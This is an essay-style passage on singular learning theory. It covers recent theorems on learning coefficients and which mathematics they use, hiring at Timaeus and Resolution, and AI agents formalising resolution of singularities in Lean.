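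In a 2026 paper, Watanabe argues that singularities matter in wide networks by comparing a network that trains all its weights with one whose input weights are random and frozen. The frozen network is regular, and with one input, one output and 128 units its λ is 64, the value Vaintrob had assigned to the full network. With 100 inputs, 100 outputs and 10,000 hidden units, the generalisation error is about 500,000/n for the frozen network and at most about 13,737/n for the trained one. Training the input weights too reduces the error because it makes the model singular.

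But the theorem assumes that n is much larger than the width, so it does not answer the objection about the order of limits. Watanabe's own formula for the frozen network shows the crossover. Before he takes n to infinity, each direction contributes nν/(nν + 1), as in MacKay's smoothed count, where ν measures how strongly that direction affects the output.

A similar argument took place in the comments on *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, a LessWrong post from April 2026. One commenter objected that the theory studies the limit of infinite data, which seemed "a bizarre setting for studying generalization", since generalising means guessing correctly from little data. A defender of the theory replied that people who apply mathematics to the real world use expansions around such limits very successfully, and that "theory alone cannot tell you when they are valid".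 The first commenter guessed that networks usually generalise correctly at smaller n than the singular expansion needs, and added that one can also test an expansion by estimating the neglected terms or solving particular cases. The crossover calculation is one such test, and it shows that the expansion's validity depends on how the small curvatures are distributed, which has to be measured for a real language model.

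### Which mathematics to learn

Vaintrob praises the experiments on language models but says that none of them are "properly SLT results". They measure free energies, susceptibilities and heat capacities, and he would prefer those names. The LLC estimate is a kind of heat capacity. It is the excess loss divided by temperature, and each quadratic direction contributes 1/2, as in introductory statistical physics. He uses it himself in work with Nina Panickssery on networks that memorise or generalise modular addition, but he objects when researchers treat a successful measurement as evidence that singularities explain what they measured. According to the summary of Hoogland's 2025 talk, for example, the theory explains why networks generalise through degeneracy in their loss landscapes.

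If Vaintrob is right, a theorist of large networks needs statistical physics and probability more than algebraic geometry. *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, written after a conversation with him, draws this conclusion. Its author used to suggest singular learning theory, among other things, to newcomers who liked mathematics, but now suggests mean-field theory and Tensor Programs, Greg Yang's framework for very wide networks. Yang used tools from random matrix theory and free probability, which deals with sums and products of large random matrices. His framework yields a practical rule for choosing training settings on a small network and reusing them on a wider one.

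These theories depend on how one takes the limit of infinite width. If a network with N hidden units scales its output by 1/√N, each weight moves so little during training that the network learns no new features. If it scales by 1/N, the weights' movement does not shrink as N grows, and the network can learn features. Watanabe's theorem doesn't cover this choice because it assumes a fixed width.

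Vaintrob still expects singularities to matter in low-dimensional parts of a network, once the effect of the many weak directions has been accounted for. Physicists can already handle simple cubic and quartic singularities within field theory, and Vaintrob calls for a theory that does the same for singularities in general. Whoever builds it would have to know both subjects. His own post shows the risk of working from memory in one of them. He understood the singular theory well enough to choose a revealing test case, but the λ he gave for it was too large by a factor of eleven, an error that Gerraty and Watanabe caught.

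## New theorems and the mathematics they used

Extending singular learning theory seemed the kind of work most likely to require algebraic geometry. Seven theoretical papers from 2025 and 2026 allow a small test of this, because readers can check which mathematics each proof depends on. Some of the papers compute a learning coefficient exactly, some bound it, and some extend the theory to settings that Watanabe did not treat.

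Several of the papers cite Hironaka's theorem, and how much geometry they need depends on how they use it. Citing it to guarantee that λ exists takes no geometry. Finding a particular λ by blowing up K by hand takes some, though often only substitutions like a = u, b = uv. Proving something new about data in the resolved coordinates takes the most, because the author has to know how those coordinates change both K and the noise.

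### A model of test scores

Item response theory is a branch of statistics that estimates people's ability from their answers to a test. Suzuki, Ikejiri and Kurumadani (2026), in *Watanabe's Learning Coefficients in Item Response Theory*, study a standard model in which respondent i answers item j correctly with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−aⱼ(θᵢ − bⱼ))).

Here θᵢ is the respondent's ability and bⱼ is the item's difficulty. The discrimination aⱼ measures how sharply the item separates stronger respondents from weaker ones. The probabilities depend on abilities and difficulties only through their differences, so Suzuki and colleagues fix the first ability at zero, which leaves 2M + N − 1 parameters for M items and N respondents. The model is still singular, because doubling every discrimination while halving every ability and difficulty changes no probability, and an item's difficulty has no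 effect when its discrimination is zero.

Suzuki and colleagues find λ and m for every true distribution that the model can reproduce. At any best parameter,

λ = (r + S)/2,

where r is the rank of the Hessian of K, and S counts the items with zero discrimination whose difficulty equals the ability of every respondent. Such items put product terms like a²b² into K, which the Hessian does not register.

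With 20 items and 30 respondents there are 69 parameters, so a regular model would have λ = 34.5. If abilities differ and every item has nonzero discrimination, λ is 34. If every answer is correct with probability one half, λ is only 10. If everyone instead answers one item correctly with probability 0.501 and the rest with probability one half, λ jumps to 24.5. That item must have nonzero discrimination, so everyone can have the same probability of answering it correctly only if all abilities are equal. This fixes 29 abilities, each adding 1/2 to λ. Vaintrob's complaint that λ depends on the exact shape of the loss applies here too.

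The coin-flip case is short enough to work through. Take two items and two respondents, so that the parameters are a₁, a₂, b₁, b₂ and the second respondent's ability θ. Near the point where all five are zero, K equals, up to constant factors,

a₁²s₁ + a₂²s₂, where sⱼ = bⱼ² + (bⱼ − θ)².

Suzuki and colleagues blow up the origin of the discriminations. Where a₁ is larger than a₂, they substitute a₂ = a₁c, which has Jacobian |a₁|. K becomes a₁²(s₁ + c²s₂), and the bracket is θ² + b₁² + c²b₂² up to constant factors. The coordinate a₁ gives (1 + 1)/2 = 1. The three terms in the bracket share no variables and contribute 1/2 each, for a total of 3/2. λ is the smaller of 1 and 3/2, so λ = 1 and m = 1, whereas a regular model with five parameters would have λ = 5/2.

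An integral gives the same answer without a blow-up. For fixed b₁, b₂ and θ, the discriminations with K < ε fill an ellipse of area πε/√(s₁s₂). The integral of 1/√sⱼ over bⱼ grows like log(1/|θ|) as θ approaches zero, and the square of that logarithm has a finite integral over θ. The low-loss volume is therefore proportional to ε, so λ = 1 and m = 1. With one respondent, sⱼ is bⱼ², and the integral of 1/|bⱼ| diverges. Limiting the ellipse to the bounded parameter region then leaves a factor of log(1/ε) for each item, so m = 3, which agrees with the paper's formula.

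The only other blow-up in the paper handles a plain sum of squares, and computing the volume of a ball would give the same result. The remaining steps compare K with simpler functions, count ranks, and use a lemma from Lin that learning coefficients add when the terms share no variables. So the paper uses resolution, but a reader who knows calculus could replace it.

Suzuki and colleagues take a limit that is unusual for this subject. One sample is a whole table of answers, so n is the number of times the same respondents take the same test. Analysts normally add respondents, which adds parameters as well as data, and Suzuki and colleagues say their formulas do not directly cover that case.

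### Exact values from ranks

The units of a polynomial network raise their input to a fixed power. The functions the network can compute form a curved shape in the space of polynomials, and this shape can have singular points of its own. Graziani (2026), in *A Note on the Learning Coefficient of Exceptional Singularities*, shows that, contrary to expectation, λ often does not drop when the true function lies at such a point, even though the shape there is singular for reasons other than a unit dropping out of the network.

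Two plane curves illustrate the difference. The curve (t² − 1, t³ − t) passes through the origin at both t = 1 and t = −1, so it crosses itself there. Suppose t is the only parameter, the truth is the origin, and K is the squared distance from it. Near t = 1 the point moves away from the origin at nonzero speed, so K is approximately quadratic and λ is 1/2, as it would be if the truth were any other point on the curve. The second branch doubles the low-loss volume without changing its exponent. The curve (t², t³) has a cusp at the origin. Its speed at t = 0 is zero, K is t⁴ + t⁶, and λ is 1/4. The cusp here is in the set of functions the model can compute, whereas in the earlier examples it was in the set of best parameters.

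Graziani's theorem has the same two cases. Let d be the number of parameters minus the dimension of the network's symmetry group. If the map from weights to functions has a derivative of rank d at every best parameter, then λ = d/2 and m = 1. If the rank falls to r < d at a best parameter inside the parameter region, and that parameter leaves no unit unused, then

λ ≤ (d + r)/4.

For the cusp, d is 1 and r is 0, and the bound of 1/4 is exact. Graziani had fully worked out the best parameters for one singular point, where d is 8 and the rank never falls, so λ is 4.

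The decisive step uses the constant rank theorem from multivariable calculus. The theorem gives coordinates in which the network's map drops some of its variables, so K is comparable to a sum of squares. Graziani needed algebraic geometry to find these singular points and remove the symmetries, but not to compute λ afterward. An appendix checks each hypothesis of Watanabe's theorem. For example, the average of f² for this model is K(2 + K), which confirms relatively finite variance.

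The bound for a falling rank is older than the alignment researchers knew. It can be written as r/2 + (d − r)/4, which equals (d + r)/4 and has the same form as the bound Bushnaq proved in 2024 after failing to find it in the literature. Graziani takes it from a corollary in Lin's paper on ideal-theoretic strategies, published in a journal of algebraic statistics in 2017. Lin's version covers losses that are sums of squares. The earlier result does not diminish Bushnaq's elementary proof, but someone who had read that literature could have cited Lin for most of the result.

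Cullen and colleagues also compute a rank for the networks of squaring units in which they found λ = 100. Each hidden unit contributes an output weight times (w·x)², and the network adds up these contributions. Algebraic geometers call the set of all such sums a secant variety. At a typical point of the variety, λ is half the variety's dimension, and that dimension is the rank of the derivative of the map from weights to functions. The study of secant varieties is projective geometry, a different part of algebraic geometry from resolution of singularities.

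Cullen and colleagues' explicit formula, λ = K(d + p − 1)/2 for K hidden units, d inputs and p outputs, holds while this number stays below half the dimension of the space of possible functions. It also assumes that the secant variety is as large as a count of parameters allows. This assumption fails with one output, three inputs and two hidden units, where the formula gives λ = 3. Rotating the two weight vectors into each other leaves (w₁·x)² + (w₂·x)² unchanged, which removes one dimension, so λ is 5/2. Cullen and colleagues state the assumption and study networks with more outputs, so this example does not refute them. A user who copied the formula without the assumption would get the wrong value, but could find the mistake with linear algebra.

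*Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* cites earlier exact results for nonlinear networks, obtained by Aoyagi for tanh units with one input and for ReLU units.

### Upper bounds from a single region

In *Upper Bounds*, Yuki Kurumadani wanted to bound λ at points where the set of best parameters is singular. Kurumadani's earlier formula covered only the smooth points of that set and sometimes gave values far above the known ones.

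Kurumadani explains the new upper bound on λ as a shopping rule. Each nonzero term in the activation function's power series is a shelf of items, each priced at the term's degree. The budget is the number of input weights of the redundant hidden units, which the true function does not need. The shopper buys the cheapest items first, may buy a fraction of an item, and buys at most as many items as these units have output weights. λ is at most half the number of items bought plus half the rank of the Hessian.

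The tanh network that Vaintrob used has one input, one output and 128 hidden units, all redundant because the target is zero. The power series of tanh has only odd terms, which are given weights 1, 3, 5 and so on. A total weight of 128 covers the first eleven terms, which use 121, and 7/23 of the twelfth. That makes about 11.30 terms, and half of that is 5.65, the exact value that Aoyagi and Watanabe had found.

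Kurumadani proves the rule by repeated blow-ups, at one stage following only one chart to the end. This gives an upper bound on λ because the volume of a single region of nearly optimal parameters is a lower bound on the total low-loss volume, and more volume means a lower λ. Scaling, as in the earlier tanh calculation, can also identify the region and its volume, so the bound does not require resolution of singularities. Proving equality requires examining the remaining charts to show that no other region is larger.

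The rule's upper bound is sometimes too high because another region contains more of the low-loss volume. For the product of two 2×2 matrices with target zero, the rule gives λ ≤ 2, but the true value is 3/2. Most of the low-loss volume in that example came from products in which one matrix is close to rank one. Kurumadani's rank condition fails when the matrix of input weights has rank one, so the proof excludes those points. For d×d matrices, the rule gives d²/2, which is a third too high whenever d is even.

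### Programs as points in a continuous space

In *Programs as Singularities* (2025), Murfet and Troiani apply the theory to computer programs, which they represent as Turing machines. A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer in which a table of rules determines each step, and a universal Turing machine can simulate any other by reading its table. Murfet and Troiani let the universal machine misread entries of the table with small probabilities and treat those probabilities as parameters. An ordinary program is then a point in a continuous space, and a Bayesian can infer the program from examples of its input and output.

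The first derivatives of the error probability have a concrete meaning. Let gᵢ(x) be the number of ways in which one misreading of entry i spoils the answer on input x. Murfet and Troiani replace K with a polynomial H that agrees with it up to constant factors and an additive constant in the loss, and show that

∂²H/∂wᵢ∂wⱼ = 2E[gᵢ(x)gⱼ(x)],

where E averages over inputs. The Hessian has full rank exactly when no entry's effects are a combination of the effects of other entries. The step that turns derivatives into counts of errors comes from linear logic, a formal system that keeps track of how many times a proof uses each assumption.

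Suppose there are two equally likely inputs and two table entries. Entry 1 can spoil the answer on the first input in two ways, entry 2 can spoil it in one way, and neither affects the second input. To leading order H is ½(2w₁ + w₂)², and its Hessian has rank 1. The earlier rank bounds, which would put λ between 1/2 and 3/4, do not apply because they assume that each parameter can move both up and down, and an error probability cannot be negative. The program is therefore at a corner of the parameter space, where the region H < ε is a triangle of area ε/2 instead of a strip, so λ is 1. Entries with matching effects lower the rank here but not λ, which one can see by drawing the region.

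Murfet and Troiani's upper bound on λ, which they cite from Lin and compute from the powers of w that appear in H, still holds at a corner. If a program corrects any single misreading, all the gᵢ vanish and H has no terms below degree four, so the bound is at most d/4. The same bound follows from considering a ball of radius proportional to ε^(1/4), since a fixed fraction of the ball lies inside the corner. A machine with three symbols and four states has d = 84, so error correction would reduce λ to at most 21, compared with 42 for a regular model. Two programs that compute the same function can thus have different learning coefficients, and with enough data the posterior favours the one with the lower coefficient.

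Apart from these citations, the argument uses logic, counting and linear algebra. Murfet and Troiani add that studying derivatives beyond the second requires "more algebraic geometry".

### Beliefs and policies

In *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026), David Jin, an economist at Yale, asks what a person comes to believe when several explanations fit the evidence equally well. The paper defines the local learning coefficient as the lower limit of log V(ε)/log ε for parameters near a chosen point, as ε and then the neighbourhood shrink. A lower limit exists even when the limit does not, so no theorem is needed to show that the coefficient exists.

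One of Jin's examples is a worker with a disappointing career who has to infer an ability q and circumstances c, both between 0 and 1. With a fixed number k between 0 and 1,

K = ½q²[(c − k)² + (q − c)²].

K is zero along the line q = 0, where the worker has no ability and circumstances do not matter. It is also zero at the point q = c = k, where the worker has ability but circumstances exactly cancel it. The near-optimal region is a strip about √ε wide along the line and a disc of radius about √ε at the point, so λ is 1/2 on the line and 1 at the point. After 10,000 observations the posterior odds are about 100 to 1 in favour of the line, ignoring constants, so the worker ends up blaming a lack of ability.

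Jin calls each equation that an explanation needs, such as q = 0, a coincidence. If K grows as a sum of terms, one for each coincidence, and each term is proportional to the size of that coincidence's violation raised to its own power 2ρ, then λ is the sum of 1/(2ρ) over the coincidences. One coincidence with ρ = 1 gives λ = 1/2, while two with ρ = 3 give λ = 1/3. The posterior would then favour the explanation that needs two coincidences, because they don't have to hold as exactly.

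The argument so far uses only calculus. Jin can't get the rest from Watanabe's formula, because it describes the distribution of the free energy at large n, and Jin needs beliefs to converge along almost every infinite sequence of data. Jin therefore cites Hironaka's theorem and works inside its charts. There, as in Watanabe's proof, the log likelihood relative to a best parameter after t observations is −x² + xξ_t, where x is √t·u^k and ξ_t is the noise. This is at most ξ_t²/4. Jin uses a version of the law of the iterated logarithm to bound ξ_t at all late times by a multiple of √(log log t). The noise can therefore raise the likelihood by at most a power of log t, while a difference in λ changes the odds by a power of t, which is eventually larger.

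Jin uses this result to study people whose actions affect what they observe. If such a person settles on one action for good, that action must be the best response to some belief that gives weight only to explanations with the smallest λ. In some cases no action meets this condition, and behaviour cycles forever. Jin writes that the project would have been impossible without Watanabe's textbook.

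Elliott and colleagues faced a similar difficulty when they extended the free energy formula to reinforcement learning. Their data are runs produced by many policies, such as earlier versions of the agent. To estimate the regret G(w) of policy w from a run that another policy produced, they multiply the run's regret by the ratio of the run's probability under w to its probability under the other policy. These weighted regrets are independent but have different distributions, so Watanabe's theorem for identically distributed samples does not apply.

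Their proof uses a central limit theorem for such samples and the earlier assumption that no run has negative regret. This assumption lets coordinates that simplify G near an optimal policy also simplify its noisy estimate, as one can see when the set of possible runs is finite. G is then the sum, over all runs, of the run's probability under w times its regret. If no regret is negative, each term lies between 0 and G. In resolved coordinates G is u^(2k), so every term vanishes at least that fast, and one can divide it by u^k. With negative regrets, terms of order u could cancel and leave G of order u⁴. The noise would then dominate near the optimum, as it did for Watanabe's curve of normal distributions.

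Elliott and colleagues thank Edmund Lau, who had helped build the LLC estimator, for finding an error in the original formulation of the assumption.

### Which results needed resolution

The papers by Jin and by Elliott and colleagues, which apply the theory to economics and reinforcement learning, relied most on geometry. Although λ depends only on K, a fixed function whose low-loss volume one can often estimate directly, the free energy also depends on the noise near every best parameter. When the data do not satisfy Watanabe's hypotheses, an author has to redo the part of his proof that controls this noise. Murfet and Troiani did not have to, because they kept to independent samples and a realizable model.

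Suzuki and colleagues used an explicit blow-up to find their exact values, but an integral can replace it. Graziani found exact values from ranks, as did Cullen and colleagues. These methods were enough for all three because K reduces to squares and simple products in the cases they treat. Aoyagi's general formula for deep linear networks required a much more complicated calculation. The upper bounds needed less mathematics, since one well-chosen region is enough to prove them. Kurumadani still used blow-ups to find that region, though, and Graziani relied on Lin's work, as did Murfet and Troiani.

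The seven papers show that the type of result is a poor guide to whether a new theorem needs algebraic geometry. Murfet and Troiani could cite the free energy formula in their new setting, while Elliott and colleagues had to prove it again in theirs. The papers were chosen for their differences, so they cannot show how often new theorems need algebraic geometry.

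## Whom Timaeus hires and how newcomers are trained

Timaeus has been the main organisation applying singular learning theory to alignment since 2023, so its job advertisements show what knowledge an employer in the field does not require. In five advertisements between July 2024 and April 2026, it told applicants that they did not need to know the theory in depth, and it mentioned algebraic geometry once.

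### Five advertisements

In July 2024 Timaeus wanted two research assistants to run experiments on language models. They had to be strong Python programmers with at least the equivalent of ARENA, a course in machine learning engineering for people entering AI safety. Knowing the theory was "a plus", and familiarity with using language models was "a major plus". Timaeus expected candidates to use a language model in the coding interview.

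In early 2025 Timaeus advertised for a research lead, two research scientists and an engineer. That autumn it was hiring only an engineer, and in January 2026 it offered scientists and engineers contracts tied to particular grants. By April 2026 it had a team of about 20 and was looking for three more scientists and an engineer.

| Date | Posts | Degree | Other main requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
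| July 2024 | 2 research assistants | Bachelor's preferred | Python, machine learning engineering |
| Early 2025 | 1 lead, 2 scientists, 1 engineer | Scientists: bachelor's | Scientists: strong mathematics, research experience |
| Autumn 2025 | 1 engineer | Bachelor's | Software engineering, research infrastructure |
| January 2026 | Scientists and engineers | Scientists: graduate degree or equivalent | Scientists: strong mathematics, research or publications |
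| April 2026 | 3 scientists, 1 engineer, possibly a lead | Scientists: graduate degree or equivalent | Scientists: strong mathematics and one of three profiles |

Between early 2025 and January 2026, Timaeus raised the degree it expected of scientists but still didn't specify a branch of mathematics. A physicist or computer scientist with enough general mathematics could apply. In both hiring rounds, the scientists' listed duties were to run experiments, write up the results and, for senior people, lead projects. None involved proving theorems, so these early advertisements are good evidence about what it takes to use the theory, but not to extend it.

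Timaeus's selection process fits this reading. In January 2026, applicants did a paid four-hour exercise that simulated the job, followed by a technical interview. In April, applicants could take a coding assessment before a paid work test. Their application form included an optional item on previous work with the theory.

### Three kinds of scientist

For the April 2026 round, Timaeus described three profiles for scientists, adding that many of the best candidates would not fit neatly into one.

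The experimentalist would scale up the susceptibility methods to much larger models. Timaeus wanted someone with strong programming skills and "enough theoretical understanding to follow the research direction". A research lead would set that direction, and the experimentalist would turn it into concrete experiments.

The theorist would extend the mathematics. Timaeus asked for someone with a graduate degree, preferably a doctorate, in mathematics, mathematical physics or theoretical computer science, who was comfortable proving theorems and could connect them to predictions about experiments. It said it was looking mainly for "mathematical maturity", mathematicians' term for the ability to learn and judge unfamiliar mathematics. Programming was a plus, especially with Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

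In this profile, Timaeus listed algebraic geometry first among six examples of what its existing people had studied. The others were Bayesian statistics, information theory, statistical physics, optimisation theory and learning theory. A theorist from information theory could therefore get the job, but would join colleagues who already knew algebraic geometry.

The computational statistician would improve the sampling methods, mostly variants of SGLD, which Timaeus called "the computational backbone of everything we do". This is the only one of the three profiles that requires "deep expertise" in a particular subject, namely Markov chain Monte Carlo, the family of sampling methods that includes SGLD. The emphasis makes sense because sampling has caused several of the known faults in LLC estimates, including those in Pythia-1B, and a statistician can find such faults without resolving a singularity.

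### The people Timaeus already had

Employers usually advertise for skills they lack, and Timaeus already had expertise in algebraic geometry when it announced itself in 2023. It described its research director, Murfet, as an expert in that field, singular learning theory and mathematical logic. Hoogland and van Wingerden had master's degrees in theoretical physics, and Gietelink Oldenziel had a background in mathematics. They planned a "full stack" approach, from pure mathematics to machine learning experiments.

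Timaeus listed among its collaborators the geometer Lehalleur, the statistician Wei and five doctoral students at the University of Melbourne (Lau, Hitchcock, Gerraty, Troiani and Chen). Between them, the students have helped build and test the LLC estimator, corrected errors by Watanabe and Vaintrob, and written theoretical papers with Murfet. Timaeus could draw on this expertise without listing it in a job description.

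The advertisements therefore support only the conclusion that a team that includes a geometer can hire experimenters who know no geometry, as Timaeus did repeatedly. In 2026 its scientists reported to Murfet or to the lead of their project, so a mathematician was available when an experiment raised a theoretical question. The advertisements cannot show how the experimenters would have done without that mathematician.

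### Two paths for newcomers

Timaeus similarly divides its reading list, *Learn about SLT*, into one path for people who want to learn the theory and another for people who want to apply it. The theoretical path is for readers with a background in mathematics ("esp. algebraic geometry"), physics or statistical learning theory. They begin with Carroll's series and pen-and-paper exercises by Zach Furman, then move on to Watanabe's 2022 review and his books.

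Of the books, only Watanabe's from 2009 contains the full proofs. It quickly covers the background in algebraic geometry, empirical processes and other fields in four chapters before the main theorems. His 2018 book takes some technical results from the earlier book as given and uses them to prove most of the rest, so a reader can learn what each condition is for without first learning how to resolve a singularity.

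The applied path is for people who know machine learning. They read the papers on LLC estimation, try the example notebooks, read at least the summaries of the experimental papers, and then estimate the LLC of their own models. Neither of Watanabe's books is on this path. The reading list mentions relatively finite variance only in its note on the 2018 book, but the first paper on the applied path, by Lau and colleagues, also states the condition. An applied reader who skips that paper and goes straight to the notebooks may not learn about it.

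In 2024 Murfet told Filan that anyone who wrote to ask him what to work on would first have to describe their background. He said people who knew approximate sampling could try to explain why SGLD gives good estimates, and people from machine learning could look for stages of training in new kinds of network. Those with more mathematics could work out which uses of the theory's quantities are sound, and geometers could study jet schemes and how singularities change when the data change.

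One of his suggestions shows where applied work depends on new mathematics. Besides λ, Watanabe's theory has a second main quantity, the singular fluctuation, which controls the gap between a model's error on its training data and its error on new data. It depends on how much the loss on each data point varies across parameters drawn from the posterior, so an experimenter can estimate it from the same draws used for the LLC. But Murfet said that mathematicians know far fewer exact values for it than for λ. Until somebody derives more of them, an experimenter cannot test the estimates as Furman and Lau tested the LLC.

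When Filan asked about open problems, Murfet named only himself, Lehalleur and Chen as people with a strong background in geometry who were working on the theory. The theory interested many more people with machine learning backgrounds than people with enough mathematics for what he called "translation work", turning the theory into tools and guidance for experimenters. He thought the field was short of mathematicians, even though Timaeus was advertising mainly for programmers at the time.

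### Later openings at Resolution

By June 2026, Murfet, Hoogland and van Wingerden had joined members of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team to found a much larger nonprofit, which they first called Sequent. Two weeks after the launch, Irving, one of the founders, announced that it would be renamed Resolution, which refers both to resolution of singularities and to a method of automated proof in logic.

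Later openings for this kind of work are listed under Resolution's name. In Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the founders invite applications from theorists who want to move quickly and from empiricists who want more rigour. The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Research Scientist* listing mentions learning theory, complexity theory and scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems on tasks that people find hard to judge. It does not mention algebraic geometry, but the description is a short AI-written summary, so the omission means little. The same page lists an opening at Resolution for a Lean engineer. Months earlier, in April, Lean had been a bonus skill for a theorist.

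### AI as a supplier of geometry

Timaeus wrote in April 2026 that AI assistants were already doing theoretical calculations, running experiments and writing code for it, and that "the primary bottleneck is no longer execution but verification and supervision." It compared working with these assistants to supervising graduate students, and said that candidates who had supervised students or managed research would stand out.

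An experimenter who needs a learning coefficient or a blow-up can ask an AI system for it, so a team may no longer need to hire geometers. But if AI systems produce far more geometry than people ever did, people who can judge which of it is right and relevant may become more valuable.

The best evidence for the first conclusion came in October 2026, when Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 478* that AI agents at Resolution had written a proof of resolution of singularities in Lean. Watanabe cites this theorem at the central step of his own proof. A researcher worked with agents on a readable outline and a 112-page plan that broke the argument into small steps and closely followed the literature. One agent then directed others, which worked out the mathematics informally, wrote the Lean code and checked that the work stayed on course.

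The agents produced about 600,000 lines of Lean in about a week. The AI cost an estimated $135,000, slightly less than the $141,000 a year that Resolution pays its most junior remote engineers, according to the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Research Engineer* listing. Resolution says it has already used the library to extend parts of singular learning theory.

Other researchers have formalised mathematics related to the second half of Watanabe's proof, the control of random noise. *Statistical Learning Theory in Lean 4* (Zhang, Lee and Liu, 2026) covers empirical processes, including Dudley's theorem, which bounds how large a random function is likely to get. According to *AI4SLT*, a conference paper on the same project, people designed the proof strategies and AI agents wrote the detailed proofs. The "SLT" in that title stands for statistical learning theory, the broader field.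 Dudley's theorem does not by itself give the convergence that Watanabe needs, but a complete formal proof of the free energy formula could use this kind of tool.

The proof of resolution is weaker evidence that AI can supply new geometry. Mathematicians had accepted Hironaka's theorem for sixty years, so the agents had a literature to follow, and nobody expected them to find it false. A new theorem has no such literature to divide into 112 pages of steps. But AI systems also find new mathematics. In their launch post, Resolution's founders point to the recent disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. They expect their own work to depend more on people and AI systems taking turns, because a research programme rarely begins as a list of well-defined problems.

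### What a proof checker can settle

A proof checker such as Lean confirms that a conclusion follows from its stated assumptions. Using one would have exposed some of the errors made so far. The learning coefficient that Vaintrob gave from memory for the tanh network was wrong, so no valid proof could have reached it. Lean would also have rejected the faulty step that Hitchcock noticed in Watanabe's 2009 book. But someone would first have had to write these arguments in Lean, and people seldom do that when they think they already remember the number.

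A checked theorem can also mean something different from what its reader thinks. Mathlib, the main mathematical library for Lean, assigns the value 0 to the ordinary integral of a real function when that integral diverges. This convention is convenient for programmers, but it matters here because one definition of λ depends on where an integral begins to diverge. Take K = w² with w between −1 and 1. For c below 1/2,

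∫ K^(−c) dw = 2/(1 − 2c),

and the integral diverges once c reaches 1/2, which is λ. Now consider the claim that the integral is at most 100. On paper it is true up to c = 0.49 and false for every larger c. In Mathlib it becomes true again at c = 1/2, because the divergent integral counts as 0. Lean would accept a proof that the integral is at most 100 at c = 1, and someone who read the statement without knowing the convention could conclude that λ is greater than 1.

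Experienced users avoid this by adding a condition that the integral converges, or by using a version of the integral that can be infinite. A reader needs to know what λ is and how Mathlib defines integrals to notice that the condition is missing. Calculus is enough to understand λ here, but the reader would need some geometry for a statement about charts or exceptional divisors.

Assumptions about a real network are harder to check. A formal version of Watanabe's theorem would partly help, because nobody could apply it in Lean without dealing with every hypothesis. Someone applying it directly to a ReLU unit would have to prove that the loss on each sample is analytic, and would fail because ReLU has a kink. But proving relatively finite variance for a language model requires a mathematical description of the distribution of human text, which nobody has, so the user would have to leave that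 condition as an unproved assumption.

An inexperienced reader may not see how much depends on that assumption. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians, describes Watanabe's conditions as analyticity and "a mild variance bound". The bound is mild for realizable models, but Watanabe warns that it generally fails for singular models that cannot represent the true distribution. The invitation also calls it "a central open question" whether the theory's geometry predicts which solutions gradient descent selects. Proving Watanabe's theorem in Lean would not answer that question, because the theorem is about the Bayesian posterior.

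Resolution's founders acknowledge that an experiment could always add to the confidence a formal proof provides, because their theories will describe simplified versions of training. They also suggest that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and a proof checker cannot determine whether a definition captures what its author wanted to study.

### Checking an answer by counting

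Someone who can't follow a resolution can still check some of the answers an AI system gives. Suppose an experimenter asks for the learning coefficient of Watanabe's three-parameter example, K = (ab + c)² + a²b⁴, and gets 1, the wrong answer that simple scaling suggests. The experimenter can test it against the volume definition by drawing a billion random points with every parameter between −1 and 1 and counting how many have K < ε.

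An exact calculation gives an expected count of about 1.67 million at ε = 10^(−4) and about 1,740 at ε = 10^(−8), a drop by a factor of 960. A learning coefficient of 3/4 would give a factor of 1,000 and a coefficient of 1 would give 10,000, so the experimenter can rule out a coefficient of 1 with a few lines of code.

The same test fails for larger models. For the tanh network with 128 units, each tenfold reduction in ε eventually divides the volume by about 450,000, so random points almost never land in the region. SGLD can explore the region near a minimum, but its accuracy is part of what the experimenter wants to check. The experimenter then needs an exact theorem, and someone has to check that it applies to the network in question. AI can speed up both tasks, but a person still has to judge whether they were done properly. For learning coefficients of large singular models, that person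 will often need to understand some algebraic geometry.

### The cost of each hiring mistake

An organisation that requires algebraic geometry of every applicant will turn away good experimenters. In Murfet's account, people who knew machine learning far outnumbered those who knew the mathematics, so the loss could be large. If one suitable applicant in twenty knew algebraic geometry, requiring it would rule out the other 95%, including people who could have improved the sampler or found the fault that Ji and colleagues found in Pythia-1B.

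If Timaeus ignored geometry when hiring and chose 20 people at random from the same pool, it would have a 36% chance of hiring no geometers and a 74% chance of hiring fewer than two. Having at least two matters because experts also make mistakes, such as the one Lau found in the work of Elliott and colleagues.

An organisation also notices one of the two mistakes sooner than the other. A team with too few experimenters soon sees that its experiments are not getting done, and it can relax its requirements in the next hiring round. But a team may publish several papers that share an error if none of its members can check the foundations, and each paper makes the next look more secure. Outsiders may catch the error, as Gerraty and Watanabe did for Vaintrob, but only if the work is public and somebody with the right knowledge happens to read it.

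The sensible policy is therefore to hire a few people who know the geometry and not require it of anyone else. A small team might need only one geometer and a second it can consult, roughly as Hitchcock and Hoogland used Lehalleur's help. Timaeus followed a similar policy in April 2026, when it advertised for a theorist, an experimentalist and a statistician. It preferred mathematical maturity to knowledge of any one subject, which was reasonable because Murfet was already there. A new organisation without someone like Murfet would have more reason to require algebraic geometry of its first theorist.

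AI strengthens the case for this division of labour, since one geometer can now check work that would once have needed several, but it also makes that geometer harder to replace. Resolution's founders write that people acquire research judgement through long experience and intensive mentorship, and that AI systems do not yet have as much of it as the best researchers. Yet they do not currently plan to recruit or develop early-career researchers who would need much mentorship. They admit that this may reduce opportunities for younger researchers, and have asked for ideas on how the field could create posts for them, such as postdoctoral positions.
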